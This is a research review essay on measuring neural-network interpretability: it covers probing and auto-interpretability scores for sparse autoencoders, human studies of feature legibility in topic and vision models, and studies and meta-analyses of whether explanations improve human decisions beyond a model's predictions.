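Chanin recommends reporting sparse probing, while Korznikov and colleagues warn that random latents can inflate it. These findings are compatible because Chanin asks whether the score ranks autoencoders consistently and in the right order. A score can do that even if random weights get 0.745, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

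Neither finding shows that probing measures legibility. On Chanin's artificial data, sparse probing with 16 latents correlated with recovery of the true features at between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the task. But those features are random directions with index numbers. A typical task is to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, and there is nothing about feature 1,347 for a person to understand. An autoencoder could recover every one of these features perfectly and be no help to a reader. (Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability this way, because it needs real text.)

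Understanding a network may well require recovering its true features, but those features are legible only if people can recognise them. Sparse probing doesn't test this, because the researchers supply the labels. As with Fisher's ratio, a latent that identifies doctors gets the same score whether it responds to the word "hospital" or to something nobody can name.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a language model describes the latents that probes rely on and ranks them by relevance, and the researchers rebuild each probe from the most relevant ones. If some latents were picking up accidental patterns, dropping them should have helped the probe on a different kind of text. For one task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight of its latents, which makes the concept harder to interpret than the probe's accuracy suggests.

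### When auto-interpretability moves and probing doesn't

If both scores simply measured separability, they should tend to move together. Delisle and Tan found a case in which they didn't.

Language models often produce a few extremely large values at certain tokens, known as massive activations. These can concentrate up to 99.9% of a representation's variance in a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of latents, so each training run uses a different set. Deleting those latents has a large effect on the model, and many of them have no obvious meaning. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards.

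They then scored the 100 latents whose deletion did the most damage. In Pythia-1.4B, AUROC for these latents' descriptions rose from 0.551 to 0.732. With the language models' roles swapped, it rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Sparse probing results with 20 latents, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model tested. Auto-interpretability scores therefore depend on something that this probing test does not measure.

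The two tests use different latents, though. Probing uses those that best predict a label, so it probably already excluded the meaningless ones. For 100 randomly chosen latents in Pythia-1.4B, AUROC hardly changed (0.773 before and 0.755 after). The improvement came mostly from changing which latents counted as important, and it didn't occur in every model. Scores for the top latents fell from 0.835 to 0.742 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.800 to 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B.

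The change could still help someone trying to understand Pythia-1.4B, because people often start with the latents that affect the model most. Delisle and Tan used only language models as judges, so they did not test whether people would find the new latents easier to understand.

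## Do people find the features of more accurate models easier to identify?

Some researchers show people examples of what one part of a model responds to, then test whether those people can recognise, locate or describe the same thing elsewhere. The participants never guess the model's final answer, so knowing the right answer to the model's task doesn't directly help them. If more accurate models are easier to understand, participants should do better on parts from those models.

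### The word that doesn't belong

An early study of this kind looked at topic models, which find topics in a collection of documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, so "movie" and "director" might have high probabilities in a topic about film. Researchers judged these models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of documents it wasn't trained on. They also assumed that the topics were meaningful to people, and used them to browse and summarise collections.

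Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested that assumption with a task called *word intrusion*. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Participants saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. Given dog, cat, horse, pig, cow and apple, most people pick apple. If a topic has no theme, participants have to guess, and are right about one time in six. In one topic from the *New York Times*, the model's own top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" instead of the actual intruder.

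The study compared three types of topic model on about 8,400 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics for each. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen documents best. It had the highest likelihood in three of the six comparisons, and in five of the six it gave a higher rank than the other models did to the words that actually appeared. But people found its intruders least often. Within each type of model, people also tended to do worse when likelihood was higher.

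The models differed little in performance. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the correlated model gave each unseen word about 4% more probability than the next-best model did. Each trend line is based on three points.

The test may also have been harder for the models that predicted better. Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated model's intruders might come from a closely related topic. A model with 150 topics also has more near-duplicate topics than one with 50, so the intruder in a topic about museums might be "sculptor". Auto-interpretability scores have the same weakness because they depend on which non-activating texts the researchers choose.

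In a second task, participants saw the title and opening of a document along with four topics: the three that the model ranked as most relevant and an intruder to which it gave a low probability. This partly avoids the problem, because the intruder is less likely to be a closely related topic. The correlated model still generally did worst, and its results got worse as its likelihood rose. Results for the other two types of model hardly changed with the number of topics.

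### Choosing between two pictures

Borowski and colleagues designed a comparable test for the units of image networks. A participant sees nine pictures that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant then sees two new pictures, one from each extreme, and picks the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

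Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither a larger network nor more training data helped, and scores did not vary with the network's accuracy. People did slightly worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. When computer-generated images replaced the example photographs, people scored lower on more accurate networks.

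The study could have missed a small benefit. Zimmermann and colleagues designed it to detect differences of 10 percentage points between networks, the smallest they considered practically relevant. In their pilot, units within a network differed with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per network, the margin of error on the difference between any two networks is about 4.5 points. A gain of two or three points could easily go undetected, though it would be small compared with a 25-point gain in accuracy.

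A score of 80% also exaggerates how well people understood the units, because the new pictures came from the very top and bottom of each unit's range of activity. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme pictures for two of the networks. Scores fell sharply even when the pictures came from the 99th percentile, and with computer-generated examples they fell close to chance.

### Getting the answer by elimination

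Participants can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating examples are full of corn and one of the two new pictures shows corn, participants can infer that the other picture is the answer, whatever it shows.

Colin and colleagues measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with pictures ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate the unit. These middle-ranked pictures reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on that knowledge should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

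With the proper examples, ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32. Subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the ranking:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| With useful examples | 83% | 80% |
| Without useful examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(The paper gives ViT-B/32's gain as 27 points, but its own figures give 26.4.)

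Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for participants who start at 60% and 46.4 for those who start at 53.6%. By this measure the two gains are practically equal, with ResNet-50 very slightly ahead. The standard error on the difference between the two gains in points, estimated from the spread in the earlier pilot, is nearly 3 points, so a difference of 3.4 is weak evidence for ranking either model above the other.

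The control is still a serious problem for the older task, because the six-point difference between baselines is larger than most of the differences between networks. Participants who answer by elimination have learned what doesn't activate the unit, but that knowledge won't help them choose between two pictures without corn.

### An automated version of the test

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two pictures look and that had learned from human judgments. For each new picture, they compute its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is $\Delta_+$ for the correct picture and $\Delta_-$ for the other, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

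$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that they fitted to a small part of the human data. Averaging $p$ over 20 pairs of pictures gives a unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

This is an interpretability score in the sense used so far, but its inventors checked it against people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked. Across single units it correlated with the human results at 0.80, when noise in those results would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82. Across network averages the correlation was 0.98. The inventors also picked out the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks before anyone had judged them. In a new experiment with 236 people, participants did better than usual on the high-scoring units and worse on the low-scoring ones. (An earlier attempt was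 less successful. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used an older similarity measure that matched people reasonably well only in a network's early layers.)

Across 835 networks, the automated score fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in score between networks. Networks differed mostly in how many units were very hard to identify, while the easiest units were about equally easy in all of them.

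The average score also fell within a single network, a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through ImageNet. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept rising. The architecture and training images stayed the same, so neither can explain the decline. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replace them with more complicated ones that people find harder to recognise.

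The score was above chance before any training because many of the units responded to colour. This may be a correct result, as with the latents of random language models.

The automated score has the same flaw as the task it imitates: it also compares new pictures with the weakly activating examples, so elimination can raise the score. If elimination is easier with less accurate networks, that could produce part of the negative correlation, but only two networks have a measured baseline. The human data used to check the score came from fully trained networks, so the result for early training is an extrapolation.

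*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clear and consistent a unit's example pictures are, and compares these scores with human judgments in user studies. Vision transformers usually scored lower, but so did the smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Among convolutional networks, the results therefore suggest that more accurate models are easier to interpret.

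Studies of single units may also miss differences in how easy networks are to understand, because networks differ in how many unrelated things each unit responds to. A network could contain very clear concepts and still score badly if it spread each one over many units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared people's understanding of units with their understanding of learned directions.

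### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tries to avoid both problems. Participants judged the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of units, and the tasks had no wrong answer they could rule out. The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled pictures, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on pictures with captions. The last four are foundation models, meant for reuse on many tasks. ViT-S is smaller than the other five.

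The researchers took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph and each network, they picked the three latents that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different latents depending on the network. In a pilot, they had found that testing more latents gave a steadier average than testing each one more often.

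For every latent, participants saw a computer-generated image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that do the same, and a heat map on each photograph showing where the latent is active. They then did one of two tasks:

- In the *localizability* task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active.
- In the *semanticity* task, they wrote a short description of what the latent represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

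About 440 people took part. The analysis uses 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

A click's score depends on how hot the chosen spot is on the new photograph's heat map. Let $p$ be the share of pixels cooler than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share cooler than the map's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

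If 70% of the pixels are cooler than average, a click on a spot hotter than 94% of them scores 0.9, and a click on a spot hotter than only 35% scores 0.25.

Descriptions are scored on *plausibility* and *agreement*. CLIP measures plausibility by comparing the description with small crops around the point in each of the nine photographs where the latent activates most strongly. Descriptions written for other latents score about 0.19, and the best descriptions score about 0.35. A language model measures agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are.

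The table shows each network's median, with localizability as a percentage. The accuracies come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre. They are the accuracies of a linear classifier on each network's representation, so they measure classifiability.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
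|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.2% | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on both tasks. People were most confident in their understanding of DINOv2, although they located its latents worst and described them least consistently.

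### What six networks can show about accuracy

Across the six networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with localizability, −0.60 with plausibility and −0.48 with agreement. The researchers also correlated these three human measures with the networks' performance on two other tasks, labelling every region of a picture and working out which regions belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

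The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With six networks, the reported correlation of −0.48 for localizability has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the true relation could be strongly negative or moderately positive. The paper calls this figure a rank correlation, but the published accuracies reproduce it only as an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The rank correlation is about −0.75, which is still not statistically significant with six networks but looks much less like independence. The accuracies also span less than six percentage points, so the study provides little evidence about a wider range. The paper lists the small number of networks as a limitation.

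Pairs of networks with similar accuracy are more informative. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are within 0.1 points of each other on ImageNet, but people located DINOv3's latents much better, by 79.6 to 71.0. ViT-B and CLIP differ by 0.7 points in accuracy and 6.3 in localizability. Accuracy therefore can't be what determines how well people do on this task. If a score gave DINOv2 and DINOv3 the same value because they classify equally well, it would miss a difference that people can detect. (Their descriptions were about equally plausible, so the difference is mainly in locating.)

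These pairs don't show whether raising accuracy helps or hurts, because the networks also differ in how they learned. The supervised networks learned from categories that people had chosen and named, which could make their latents easier to recognise regardless of the networks' accuracy. ViT-S and ViT-B come closest to a comparison within one family. ViT-B, the larger network, was 0.7 points more accurate and its latents were 5.7 points easier to locate, but their descriptions were no more plausible.

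The autoencoders could also have affected the comparison. They reproduced about 72% of the variation in the two supervised networks' representations and 73% in CLIP's, but 80% to 90% in the other three. Participants only see what an autoencoder captures, so if the part it leaves out is hard to understand, a network can look more legible because its autoencoder is worse. Across the six networks, reconstruction quality has a correlation of about −0.76 with localizability, stronger than accuracy does. The researchers reply that DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar reconstruction quality but very different results, as do ViT-S and ViT-B. These pairs show that reconstruction quality isn't the whole explanation, though it may still be part of it.

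### How much depends on the heat maps

The paper's strongest finding concerns *locality*, or how concentrated a latent's activity is in one part of a picture. The researchers measure it on the heat maps with

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $x$ lists the heat values of the $n$ pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If every pixel is equally hot, $H$ is 0. If all the heat is on one pixel, it is 1. Networks with more local latents did better on all three human measures, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

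Some of this may result from how localizability is scored. Suppose one latent responds to beaks and another to snow, and a participant understands both perfectly. A click on the beak lands on the hottest part of the map and scores close to 1. In a snowy landscape, the heat is spread almost evenly, so tiny differences decide which patch of snow is hottest. A click on any patch shows the same understanding but scores only about 0.5 on average.

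Guessing doesn't explain the relation, because random clicks score lower on local latents. A random click scores $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the map's average, so the paper's chance level of 0.5 is correct only when that fraction is half. On a concentrated map, the fraction might be 80%, and a random click would then average 0.35.

A more worrying shortcut is to ignore the examples and click on the photograph's main object, such as an animal. The researchers chose latents that mattered for recognising the photograph, so many of them probably respond to that object. A participant who took this shortcut could do fairly well, especially if the network's latents are concentrated on objects and not spread over the scene. The instructions warned that the target might not be part of the main object, but the paper reports no control in which people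 clicked without seeing examples, like the one it has for the two-picture task.

Locality also predicted how well people described latents, and this is harder to attribute to the scoring method. The agreement score compares descriptions only with each other. The plausibility score uses the heat maps to choose its crops, but whole photographs gave almost the same results. But participants saw the heat maps while writing, and a diffuse map is less helpful. In the two-picture task, where position doesn't matter, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it.

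The choice of heat map also affects the ranking. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heat maps from another method, ViT-B's lead over CLIP shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, and ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. With the new scores, the correlation between localizability and accuracy is only about −0.15. This check is a little unfair to the participants, who had learned about each latent from the original kind of heat map. The gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 persisted, at 7.5 points.

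Using CLIP to score descriptions could bias the results, since CLIP is also one of the six networks. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that compare text with pictures. Both supervised networks scored higher than all four foundation models every time, and SigLIP came last even when SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP ranked third with the original scorer but fifth with BLIP. None of these models can measure whether a description is specific enough. "A bird" may match nine pictures of beaks well even if the network responds only to the beaks.

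The paper reports one other predictor. People found latents easier to identify in networks whose judgments of broad similarity matched human ones, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlation with localizability was 0.84 for one set of human judgments but wasn't significant for another. Matching people on fine details, such as which two butterflies look most alike, didn't predict localizability. The paper tests more than 30 correlations on the same six networks, so one or two should look significant by chance.

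### CLIP against the supervised ViT-B

The Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS), which measures how much accuracy remains after a translation into concepts, ranks two networks in the opposite order from these participants' results. Shen and colleagues gave the CLIP-trained ViT-B 0.808 and the supervised one 0.764, but people located the supervised network's latents better (86.0 versus 79.7) and described them more consistently.

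The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measured different things on different pictures. Shen and colleagues used photographs of birds, which CLIP classified more accurately. Participants in the other study saw latents chosen for their role in ImageNet classification, where the supervised network was slightly more accurate. In each study, the more accurate network also came out as more interpretable, so the disagreement isn't evidence that people prefer less accurate networks.

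The two studies may not have used the same supervised networks. Shen and colleagues took their pre-trained weights from the Torchvision library, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* took its supervised networks from timm. Networks with the same design can differ in their training data or settings. The IIS also applies to the whole representation, while participants judged only the latents that mattered most for particular photographs.

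CLIP may have had an advantage in the IIS as well, because Shen and colleagues fit the vectors for text concepts to CLIP's ratings. CLIP's own vector for each phrase already fits those ratings almost perfectly, while the vectors for any other network can only approximate them. A better fit doesn't guarantee that the concepts retain more accuracy, but the comparison would be fairer if the ratings came from a model that isn't being compared.

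The human result for this pair is also somewhat uncertain, because ViT-B's lead shrank so much with the second set of heat maps. The difference in agreement (0.519 against 0.440) is probably better evidence that the supervised network's latents are clearer, since it doesn't depend on how the clicks are scored.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 would make a better test than CLIP and ViT-B. They are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, and people locate DINOv3's latents better with either set of heat maps. Researchers could compute the IIS for both on ImageNet, using concepts that CLIP had not rated. If the IIS measures the kind of legibility that helps people locate latents, DINOv3 should score higher. If it mostly follows accuracy, their scores should be nearly equal.

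## Do explanations help people, beyond what the model's accuracy gives them?

Most people who use an AI system want an explanation to help them decide whether to accept its answer, and don't need to know what one of its units responds to. To test whether explanations help, researchers often compare people who work alone with people who get help from a model that gives explanations with its answers.

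An accurate model improves people's decisions even if its explanations are useless, so comparing people working alone with people using an explained model doesn't show whether the explanations helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an explained model. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so participants could have improved just by copying it more often.

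### Subtracting the prediction

Researchers can separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the model's predictions by adding a group that sees only the predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this design for a task with two possible answers. Seeing predictions tended to help people, but the study found no specific benefit from adding explanations.

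The *explanation gain* is the difference between the two assisted groups:

$$G = A_{\text{prediction and explanation}} - A_{\text{prediction alone}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of people's final decisions. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | With model A (70% accurate) | With model B (90% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 65% | 65% |
| People with the prediction | 70% | 82% |
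| People with the prediction and explanation | 74% | 82% |
| Improvement over people alone | 9 points | 17 points |
| Explanation gain | 4 points | 0 points |

A study without the middle group would conclude that model B has the better explanations, although they do nothing.

Accuracy can still affect the explanation gain, because explanations can persuade people without informing them. Suppose a person adopts the model's answer in a random fraction $q$ of cases and relies on their own judgment in the rest. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the person's is $h$, their final accuracy is $qa + (1-q)h$. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing, right or wrong, raises $q$ by some amount $\Delta q$, so

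$$G = \Delta q\,(a - h).$$

If an uninformative explanation raises $q$ by 0.2 for a person who is 65% accurate alone, the person's accuracy rises by 5 points with a model that is 90% accurate and by 1 point with one that is 70% accurate. With a model that is 50% accurate, the same explanation lowers the person's accuracy by 3 points.

Researchers can test in two ways whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them to accept the model's answer. They can choose a task on which people and the model are about equally accurate, so that people wouldn't become more accurate just by agreeing with the model more often. They can also report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers. An informative explanation should help people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones.

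### Heat maps and the scores that rank them

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested explanations of ResNet-34, an image classifier. Each of 320 lay participants saw 30 test pictures with the model's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some participants saw everyday ImageNet pictures and others saw pictures of dog breeds. For each set of pictures, one group got no explanation.

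Two groups got heat maps of the pixels that mattered to the classifier's prediction, one made with GradCAM and the other with Extremal Perturbation. A third got heat maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier, which makes them a good null control. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the test picture.

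| Explanation | ImageNet accuracy | Gain (points) | Dogs accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | | 61.7% | |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | +0.1 | 60.6% | −1.2 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | +1.4 | 56.7% | −5.0 |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | −0.4 | 61.7% | 0.0 |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | +3.6 | 57.2% | −4.5 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, so maps of what the classifier used were no more helpful than maps that ignored the classifier. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with no explanation.

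These results come from a deliberately difficult mix of pictures. The classifier was right on only about a third of them, and another third had tiny alterations designed to fool it. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, accuracy was 84.8% without an explanation and 88.8% with the best heat maps, which were GradCAM's. GradCAM's gain rose from 0.1 points to about 4, although the heat maps were the same.

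The likely reason is that people with GradCAM accepted 98.0% of the model's confident right answers, which are the most common kind of answer in ordinary use, compared with 92.2% for people without an explanation. GradCAM did not help people catch mistakes (59.4% with it and 60.8% without). The similar pictures of dogs also raised the share of right answers that people accepted, from 75.1% to 79.6%, but lowered the share of mistakes they caught from 41.7% to 33.0%.

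On ImageNet, the similar pictures improved both figures, from 85.6% to 89.3% for right answers and from 60.8% to 63.3% for mistakes. Persuasion can't explain both gains, but the participants may have learned more about what lorikeets look like than about how the classifier recognises them.

Researchers usually rank heat maps with automatic scores instead of user studies. In the *pointing game*, a map passes if its hottest point falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Another score is the intersection over union of the hot region and the box, and a third counts how often that overlap exceeds one half. A map does better on all three by highlighting the object, whether or not the classifier used it. If a classifier recognised huskies by the snow, a heat map that correctly showed this would highlight the snow and fail, even though users most need a warning in such a case.

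Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with participants' accuracy on 150 correctly classified pictures from each dataset. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for intersection over union and 0.15 for the third score. All the other correlations, for GradCAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, were between −0.12 and 0.07. The strongest correlation, 0.22, means that the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy.

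The true relation could be somewhat stronger. Only about two people judged each picture with each kind of explanation, so accuracy on a single picture is very noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The comparison also leaves out the classifier's mistakes, where a good explanation might matter most.

Researchers still evaluate new methods with scores of this kind. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reports segmentation and faithfulness scores for its concept-based heat maps, though it also evaluates human interpretability.

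### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to compare four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a picture with patches they stored during training.

In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The names of the classes were hidden, so that participants couldn't just recognise the bird. These are the results for pictures of birds:

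| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. The explanations carried some information about whether the model was right, but those from GradCAM and ProtoTree carried very little.

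In the *distinction* task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Without class names or explanations, they could only have guessed, so Kim and colleagues compared the results with the 25% expected by chance. With GradCAM on birds, participants were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but 26.4% when it was wrong.

A single average over both kinds of prediction would mostly reflect the model's accuracy. With those two figures, the average would be 53.3% for a model that is 60% accurate and 62.2% for one that is 80% accurate, even though participants did no better on either kind. Kim and colleagues avoid this by reporting the two results separately.

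They also compared the GradCAM results with three automatic scores, including the pointing game. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions, and no meaningful relation to their choices in the distinction task. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' findings.

The results for the prototype models are less certain. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE doesn't show people how strong each match is or follow the steps the models use to classify a picture. Kim and colleagues simplified these explanations because people in their pilot studies found the full version of ProtoTree overwhelming. It is a flaw in a model if its real explanation is too long for people to follow, but the simplified test may have missed some of the help that explanation could give.

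### When people and the model are equally accurate

In the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but the model alone always did better than people with the model, so it was the better choice if only accuracy mattered. The researchers therefore chose test questions on which people and the model did about equally well. On such questions, people also gain little accuracy if explanations only persuade them to agree with the model.

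They recruited 1,626 people and kept around 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and short written arguments for the reasoning questions.

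For beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%. When the model also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88%. Given the spread between participants, the true gain from highlighting is unlikely to be more than one point. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when an expert had written them.

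For beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall effect was close to zero. For book reviews, explanations made people 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

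*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* similarly found, in a 2025 experiment on house prices, that participants' estimates tended to stay closer to the model's when SHAP was the only explanation. SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input, such as floor area.

### Simple models in two policy settings

Many researchers assume that simple models are easier to understand but less accurate. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this in two settings. In one, a model predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so schools could offer them tutoring. In the other, a model predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Each study had 168 participants, who worked in education or real estate.

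Each participant used two of four systems: a decision tree, a linear regression, a random forest with SHAP, and a random forest without it. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, so most people regard it as a black box. For each system, participants predicted the output for one student or house and named the most important input for another.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the simple models and the black boxes on either task. But with about 160 answers per group, they could easily have missed a difference of up to ten percentage points. Participants in the education study predicted the model's output best with the random forest alone, while those in the housing study did best when the random forest came with SHAP explanations.

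The models' accuracies were close:

| | Education: accuracy | Education: precision | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

(Precision here is the share of correct warnings among the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest.)

The education study is thus an unusually clean comparison of a random forest with a linear regression that performs equally well on both measures. But Bell and colleagues measured whether participants could anticipate what the models would do, not whether they made better decisions, so we can't calculate an explanation gain. Participants also saw a ranking of the most important inputs for every system, including the unexplained black box. Some misunderstood the second task and named the input that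 mattered most for the particular student or house.

### What the meta-analyses compare

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks and made both comparisons from the invented example. People given a model's predictions with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given predictions without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

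Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy between people is about 8 percentage points, as it was for those who judged ImageNet pictures without explanations in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Then 0.52 is an improvement of about 4 points, and 0.09 is less than 1. The two estimates come from partly different studies, so they aren't an exact breakdown of one benefit, but most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

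Even the small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk.

Studies of newer language models don't clearly show a different result. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a gap of 0.23 on the second comparison.

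In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Haag's result, because the improvement includes any benefit from the AI's predictions, which the explanation gain is meant to exclude. The studies with explanations might have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and say it can't establish causes.

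In a study of clinicians described by the news site DHInsights, diagnostic accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model also explained the prediction. The difference was not statistically significant.

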